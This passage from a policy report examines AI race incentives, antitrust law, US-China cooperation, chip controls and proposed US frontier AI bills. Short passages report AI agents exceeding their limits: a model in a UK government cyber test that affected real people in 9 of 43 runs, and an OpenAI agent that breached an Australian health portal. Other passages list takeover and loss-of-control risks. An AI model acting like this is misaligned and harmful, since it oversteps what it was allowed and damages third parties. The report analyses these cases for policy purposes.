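Many critics see the proposals as an attempt by leading companies to protect their position. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Karpf, whose politics differ from Sacks's, argues that even if Amodei's concern is sincere, he proposed to slow everyone down when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also does not want the industry to police itself.

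A rule could favour leading labs in two ways. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden newcomers more. A mandatory wait for all labs could also preserve existing leads. If a leader and a follower three months behind both had to wait 90 days, the leader would stay three months ahead.

The second effect depends on how the rule is worded. If the wait applied only to models more capable than any before them, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, it would burden the leading company most, and the follower could use the time to catch up.

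In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, Amodei writes that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. This partly answers the concern that his company mainly wants protection, since a company with that aim would be more likely to ask for one weak national rule and immunity from liability. His position doesn't remove the burden on newcomers, though a law could do so by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier.

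A rule that benefits the company that proposes it may still reduce the danger from AI. Models of AI races differ on whether having fewer competitors makes a race safer or more dangerous. But suspicion about companies' motives makes governments less willing to give labs the legal permission they would need to slow down together.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

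An agreement to delay AI models could fall into the stricter category. If competing companies agree to produce less, customers have less to choose from and may pay more, so courts treat limits on output as a typical offence. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, but also one of the hardest to defend in court. OpenAI might even break the law by keeping its promise to assist a rival, because the two companies would have to agree that one of them would stop competing.

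Citing safety may not be enough to defend AI labs under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs that said competition was making AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

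Anthropic's six-week delay is much safer legally than a joint delay of the same length, because a lab that slows down alone has not made an agreement with a competitor. The legal risk is less clear when rivals publicly support the same idea. Soon after the September statements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that such a claim needs facts suggesting an actual agreement, beyond similar behaviour by competitors. Four executives' praise for the same idea would therefore not be enough to support the subscribers' claim.

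Much other cooperation is probably lawful. Companies can usually test each other's models, share accident reports, exchange safety methods and develop technical standards, as long as they don't use these activities to coordinate prices or releases. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. The Act also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause.

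Felstead proposes that Congress extend that act to pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information on AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cyber threats. Without any new law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A company can also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance.

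These proposals are narrower than what AI companies have reportedly sought. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had seemed somewhat sympathetic to cooperation when he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. But he has since questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

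Critics have reason to worry about a broad antitrust exemption. Companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could use those discussions to avoid competing on price, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which delays were for safety. A narrow exemption with a specific trigger, a time limit and an outside reviewer would be harder to abuse.

If Congress ordered every lab to wait, the labs would not need to agree with each other, so they would not need an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* therefore took much less legal risk than they would have by agreeing on a schedule. A law would also bind labs that did not want to slow down. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier AI, but none has passed.

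### Two industries that policed themselves

Whether voluntary promises last depends on how members check them. The American nuclear and chemical industries both adopted schemes to police themselves after disasters. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical companies in Canada started Responsible Care in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry adopted it in 1988.

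| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every company that ran an American nuclear plant | Members of the main trade association |
| Who checked them | Visiting teams that included staff from other plants | Mostly the companies themselves |
| What followed a bad result | Criticism in front of other chief executives and higher insurance costs | Very little |

Emergency reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the decade after INPO began its inspections, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone. The evidence on Responsible Care is more direct, because researchers could compare members with chemical companies that did not join. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran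 and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company that joined Responsible Care and changed nothing could benefit from its reputation while others did the work. The scheme later required its American members to obtain certification from outside auditors.

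Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from nuclear companies' shared fear that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. In terms of the five conditions, they had a very large shared downside. But fear and criticism from peers were not always enough. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The federal regulator shut the plant in 1987, partly because operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO sent the company's board a damning assessment. The company's top managers left only after both of these steps. INPO worked best when it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

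AI labs share some of that fear, since an AI disaster at one of them could lead governments to restrict them all. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn how to take its customers. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s could inspect each other's reactors without that risk because they were regional monopolies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse when many American plants later moved into competitive electricity markets, so competition need not ruin a peer inspection scheme. However, those plants were not racing to invent a more powerful reactor, as AI labs are racing to build more powerful models.

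Outside evaluators such as METR avoid part of this problem because they don't sell a competing model. Their evaluations would resemble INPO's inspections more than the Frontier Model Forum's work does. But a lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can also dismiss them, and may do so just when they have found something serious. INPO's members could not leave so easily because their insurer required them to belong.

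## How far rival governments' interests overlap

The American nuclear industry could police itself partly because a regulator and an insurer backed its inspectors. No outside body would enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it would last only as long as both governments wanted it to. That depends on what each would lose if AI went wrong and what each could gain by getting ahead of the other.

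### What both could lose and what one could win

| Outcome | Who loses | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Both | Each may trust its own labs more than its rival's |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Both | One country's models may do most of their damage in the other |
| Accidental war | Both | Leaving humans out can make weapons faster |
| One country's economic lead | Perhaps neither | Wealth can pay for military power |
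| One country's military lead | The country behind | One side's gain is the other's loss |

An AI system that copied itself across the internet could do damage in both rival countries, whichever one built it. But a government that thinks its own labs are more careful than its rival's may still want to reach dangerous capabilities first, as in Tan's model.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to design a virus with AI. By China's account of the September 2026 talks in Washington, Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). But much misuse hurts one country more than the other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used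 in cyberattacks. A Chinese lab that tightened its safeguards would bear the cost, while foreign companies might get most of the benefit.

The US and Chinese governments have agreed most explicitly on avoiding accidental war. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). ABC News reported that in September 2026 they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

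Rival governments' interests conflict most over what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. If AGI gave its owner such an advantage, a rival could lose its independence, and a share of the profits would hardly make up for that. Without such an advantage, the rival might catch up later, and other states could resist the winner together. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, therefore treats the contest as a race only if a decisive advantage is at stake.

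Belief in such an advantage also creates a shared danger. A state that expects its rival to gain one soon has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it. A bigger advantage for the winner can therefore leave both sides worse off without making either more willing to cooperate.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "AGI Racing" for the view that a state should try to reach AGI before its competitors. A government that holds this view prioritizes avoiding rules that slow its own labs and slowing down other countries' labs. The view rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is racing or soon will be.

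Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on grounds of national self-interest, so they do not ask a government to put the world's welfare above its own. They begin with the danger to the winner. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
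- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions cause society to break down.
- People gradually hand over control under competitive pressure.

These risks depend on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one still has to deal with the others. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and dropping one would lower that only to about 19%. The decision to race should depend on how much racing adds to these figures, which is much harder to estimate than the number of risks.

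The paper also gives reason to doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others completely. A losing state with nuclear weapons hidden in submarines, for example, might still be able to refuse the winner's demands. If winning is worth less than the racing states think, they have less reason to accept these dangers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its rival does. They model the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose the United States sees a 90% chance that China will race if the United States races, but only a 20% chance if it visibly holds back. Racing is then worth 2.2 on average and holding back 2.4, so restraint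 is better even with these payoffs. If the 20% were 30%, racing would be better.

But China would need a reason to hold back too. With the same payoffs, it would get 4 by racing while America held back and only 3 by joining the restraint. It would have to fear later retaliation, or think racing so dangerous that it ranked joint restraint first. The argument about influence therefore depends partly on the argument about danger, and on China accepting that argument too.

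The 2025 paper also denies that the world was already in a race to AGI. That claim is harder to maintain now, because in November 2026 Bessent described a continued American lead as the best defence against Chinese models, and the US government restricted China's access to chips the same week.

### Three objections to a deal

Supporters of an American lead argue that it provides time for safety work. Suppose the leading country needs a year to make a dangerous class of models safe, and it is six months ahead. After spending those six months on safety, it has to resume development with half the work undone or fall behind. If its rival agreed to pause for six months, it could finish. A lead and an agreement can therefore work together. A country that was two years ahead would not need the agreement, but it would need control over its own labs. A lab that used America's lead over China for safety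 work could lose its place to another American lab within weeks, so the lead provides a safety margin only if something makes all the American labs wait.

Others argue that rivals cannot check each other's promises. That matters more when a promise is tempting to break. A government that lets software launch nuclear weapons risks destroying itself through an error, so it has its own reason to keep a human in charge. A promise to keep humans in control of drones is harder to keep, because a drone that waits for an order may lose to one that does not. Limits on training more capable models are even more tempting to break, and they would need the kinds of verification that earlier sections described.

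The remaining worry is that technical exchange helps the rival, but it can also provide information about that rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about America in the same way, so this argument will appeal most to a government that expects to learn more than it reveals.

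A leader may also want its rival to have a safety technique. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A method that stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might also be suitable to share, unless it also made those systems more useful.

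### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than the country itself.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

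The danger of advancing capabilities is real because some safety methods also improve performance. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps make models safer but also makes them better products.

| Area of research | What rivals might do together | A main difficulty | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or data centre | Inspectors may learn about chips and security | Less challenging |
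| Protocols | Write common procedures for safety and incident reports | Governments or companies may bend them to their own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Share computing power or research software | A rival can use it to build more capable models | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests involving biological or nuclear weapons touch on state secrets | More challenging |

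Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something that one side has already declared. An evaluation is meant to discover what a model can do, and the results may themselves be valuable to a rival. Confirming how much computing power a lab used to train a model, by contrast, doesn't reveal how to train a better one. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what its members could learn from flying unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

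If two countries develop verification tools together, one could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them. Working together from the start could also make both countries more willing to trust the results.

Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, so they need not reveal secrets. But one that avoided every sensitive subject might not reduce much risk. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research, so their list shows where rivals can safely begin to cooperate, but not whether doing so would prevent a catastrophe.

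American and Chinese researchers have been less cautious than their governments, and they work together more than those of any other two countries. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These researchers may want a colleague's expertise or a good publication, and they can get both without their governments trusting each other.

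### Words and costly acts up to December 2026

| Date | Act | What it costs the governments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The United States, China and 26 other countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | Almost nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons | Little, unless one of them wanted to automate the decision |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Some secrecy about failures, if they use it |
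| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in major military action | Perhaps some speed in battle |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts China's remote access to AI chips | American sales, in order to slow China down |

The international summits produced mainly statements. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intention to develop AI for good. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which governments pursue a common aim separately, as distinct from collaboration, in which they work together. Governments later found it harder to agree even on statements. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which China signed.

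The national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, have done more joint work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network ran a pilot test using software from two of its members, and the American and British institutes tested models together. But China was not a founding member, so the network shows that allies can share tests, which is much easier than sharing them with a rival.

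The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to start a new round of talks in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time. Less than a week after Bessent's proposal, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and the alert channel.

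The U.S. and Chinese governments did not use the same name for AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a title, but a similar disagreement about what counts as an "incident" could make the alert channel useless.

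An alert can help the country that sends it as well as the one that receives it. If an American AI system escaped its operators and broke into Chinese hospitals, a prompt warning could help China protect them and keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the sender, like a lab deciding whether to report its own model's faults, would be tempted to wait and hope nobody noticed. If the governments agreed on a clear rule about when to send an alert, that temptation would be weaker, because staying silent would break the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and who should receive which information. By mid-November 2026, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain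 Unclear* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide". Exchanging general testing methods would be more like writing a protocol than running a joint evaluation, so it is the safer kind of cooperation. The exchange includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

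Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The promise may require very little, since a commander who takes ten seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is still "involved".

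### The chip-access rule

An American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

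The rule may cost American chipmakers sales, which the United States accepts in order to compete. It fits the second priority of AGI Racing, slowing down competitors. If it works, it lengthens the American lead and could create more time for safety work. It could also convince China that America will use any advantage against it, which would make China less likely to promise restraint.

Chips are also one of the most valuable things America could offer in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares technology and the laggard stops racing. Rented chips would suit such a bargain better than exported ones, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. The American government could still grant licences as part of a deal, but it kept export controls out of the September talks. The offer may also lose value as China builds its own chips.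 Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own.

Repeated meetings may help, because cheating is less attractive to governments that expect to deal with each other again. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), suggests that easier subjects such as farm trade can build trust first. But Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and if an understanding depends on the two leaders, that known end date could weaken the incentive not to cheat.

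### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and plans to use it to promote a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

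Governments give up little by agreeing that humans should stay in control, and both Trump and Xi have already accepted a version of the principle for military AI. Independent checks would demand more, because a lab would have to let outsiders look for faults and might have to delay a model if they found any. The compact will therefore reveal more about governments' intentions if it specifies who does the checking and what happens after a bad result.

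Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. The role is plausible because Britain has little chance of dominating the world with AI, so the leading AI powers have less reason to fear its motives. But those powers would have to show restraint themselves, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus and cannot force its members to comply, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it.

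### What mid-sized economies want

Britain, France, Japan, Canada and similar countries would suffer as much from an AI catastrophe as the countries leading the AI race, but they have little chance of winning it. This gives them more reason than the leaders to want everyone to slow down. Slowing down themselves would do little to reduce the danger, because the leaders would still be racing. They also fear depending on AI that a foreign government can take away. The American chip rule is aimed at China, but it applies to data centres in other countries, so those countries can see how far such control reaches.

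Several proposals would have mid-sized economies pool their money, chips and researchers to build frontier models together. Some call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines too expensive for one country. A joint lab would give its members models that no other government could withdraw. It might also be slow. ITER, an international fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on track to overtake it.

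Suppose using the leaders' AI is worth 10 to a mid-sized country if it keeps access and nothing if it loses access. A share in a joint lab is worth 6 after costs. The lab's models are less capable, but the country is certain to have them. The country does better with the joint lab if it thinks its chance of keeping foreign access is below 60%. If AI becomes more valuable and both numbers grow tenfold, the threshold is still 60%. Larger stakes make the country more willing to join the lab only if they also make it less confident of keeping foreign access, or if the lab's models catch up with the leaders'.

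| Value of leaders' AI | Value of joint lab | The country joins the lab if its chance of keeping access is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Below 60% |
| 100 | 60 | Below 60% |
| 20 | 6 | Below 30% |
| 10 | 8 | Below 80% |

A joint lab could make the race more dangerous by adding another competitor. If its models stayed a year behind the most capable ones, it would add little danger unless every developer adds some risk of an accident or theft. Its members could reduce the danger by agreeing to stay below a certain level of capability, but they would want something in exchange.

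In the example, the leaders could persuade the country to give up the joint lab by making its access to their models reliable enough. A promise alone might not be enough, because a later government could break it. Computing power on the country's own territory would be more convincing, as would copies of the models held by an independent body that could release them if the supplier cut off access. The country might also want a share of the profits, a vote on safety rules and a place among the inspectors who check that the leaders follow them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar exchange.

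China already offers part of this bargain without asking for restraint. Roytburg describes China's effort to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that has downloaded an open-source model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government later decides, though it may not get the next version. Such models make a joint lab less necessary, but they also spread capabilities to people not covered by any agreement.

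Some mid-sized economies can offer more than their own restraint, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials and chips that the leading labs need. If their governments acted together, they could make some of those supplies conditional on safety checks. Each country would risk losing sales and American protection, and one that refused to join could take business from the others. They would therefore have to agree among themselves before they could help the United States and China cooperate.

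## How governments, universities and civil society change companies' incentives

A government can impose rules on the labs in its own territory even if it cannot bind a foreign rival. It can take away what a lab would gain by being careless, or reward a lab for being careful. Universities and campaign groups have less power, but they influence what customers, employees and governments believe about a lab. All three also want something from the labs, which affects how much pressure they apply.

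### Fines, licences and liability

A fixed fine deters carelessness less as the stakes rise. In the original prisoner's dilemma (*a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5, *d* = 1), any fine above 2 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. But if AI becomes ten times more valuable, a lab gains 20 by being careless when its rival is careful, and a fine of 3 would do little to deter it.

Refusing a licence avoids this weakness because the lab loses the whole value of the release. Suppose a regulator detects carelessness with probability *q* and blocks the model when it does. A blocked lab earns nothing, and a careful lab whose rival is blocked earns 3 instead of 0.

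| Chance of detecting carelessness | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.7 | Chicken |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Both labs are careful |

Once *q* is above 40%, a lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, and that threshold stays the same if every payoff grows tenfold. Between 25% and 40%, the test deters a lab from carelessness only if its rival is careless, so one lab may be careful while the other is careless.

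The quality of the testing therefore matters as much as the power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) expects a proposed requirement for testing before release to constrain companies only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

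Liability also grows with the harm, but only up to what a company can pay. Anthropic was valued at about $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026. If one of its models had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion. But the company could lose no more than it was worth, so its shareholders would expect to lose only about $13 billion. Tan's proposed deposit has the same limit.

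Lawmakers have also struggled to pass liability laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that several American states moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Transparency rules burden labs less, so labs resist them less, but they also do less to reduce the temptation.

### The three American proposals

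By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in which payoffs they would mainly change.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main effect on a lab's choice |
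|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Raises *p*, the chance a lab gives to its rival being careful |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Lowers *c* and *d*, and raises *b* |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs, liability and limits on the growth of capabilities | Lowers *c* and *d*, and raises *b* and *p* |

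Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties it would place on developers, which include independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk, and which are heavier for larger developers. This information can show a lab that its rivals are being careful, which may be enough to make it careful too in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the bill would have to rely on others to act on the information, such as customers who leave a careless lab or officials who block its model.

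Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would stop a lab from selling an unapproved model. This would remove much of the reward for cutting corners and protect careful labs from losing customers to careless ones. A lab could still gain from an unapproved model if it could use that model internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

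The SAFE draft would also let CAISI make labs "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If all labs have to develop at the same speed, a lab gains little by moving staff away from safety testing, because it can't use the extra speed. This power comes closest to the common speed limit in Gan's model. Enforcing it would depend on the evaluators inside the labs, who could see capabilities before release.

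Its sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. A lab that expects limits on how fast it can develop AI has a reason to get as far as it can before they start. Superintelligence could also arrive before the measures take effect. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues as it is.

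None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. This affects labs' incentives because a weak federal law that overrides state laws can leave labs less constrained than they would be with no federal law.

California may act sooner than Congress. In November, a report commissioned by its governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state the power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. Several leading labs are based in California, so a state law could cover them all, though they could threaten to move jobs and tax revenue elsewhere.

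### What governments want for themselves

A government that slows its labs gives up some economic growth and military power, at least for a time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government opposed state rules on frontier AI because it feared they would slow development. Congress was also slow to act, and none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

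The White House became more interested in safety when it saw a threat to national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Trump administration officials had dismissed such concerns for months. The White House later set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Greater danger changed the government's behaviour in this case, but governments also want to own models that can break into an enemy's computers.

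Governments can reward care through their purchases. If a government offers a contract worth 3 to any careful lab, *a* rises from 3 to 6 and *b* from 0 to 3 in the original dilemma. Each lab then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A contract that rewards speed or obedience has the opposite effect.

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the company would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Other labs could see that refusing a government customer was expensive and that a rival could quickly take the business.

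### Testing by agreement

Governments can also test models without a law, if labs let them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The labs gave up some secrecy and got expert testing in return, including on national security risks they could not easily study alone. The institute could not stop a release, so the agreements mainly affected what each lab learned about its own models and what the government learned about both labs' models.

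Government testers also make mistakes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on and tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published an account of the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

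Publication embarrassed both the institute and the company, but it warned other testers about a mistake they could have repeated. A public body can more easily be this open because it has no customers to lose. But it may be less willing to publish if it depends on the lab's goodwill for access to the next model.

### When a company and a government want to disclose at different times

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

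The government would want to know at once, so it could secure the portal and check what the agent had done. Disclosure brings the company bad publicity and perhaps new rules, while much of the benefit goes to others. If disclosure would do the company 10 units of harm, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will reveal the incident, silence is better for the company unless being caught would do it more than 50 units of harm. A legal duty to report makes being caught worse for the company, and protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely.

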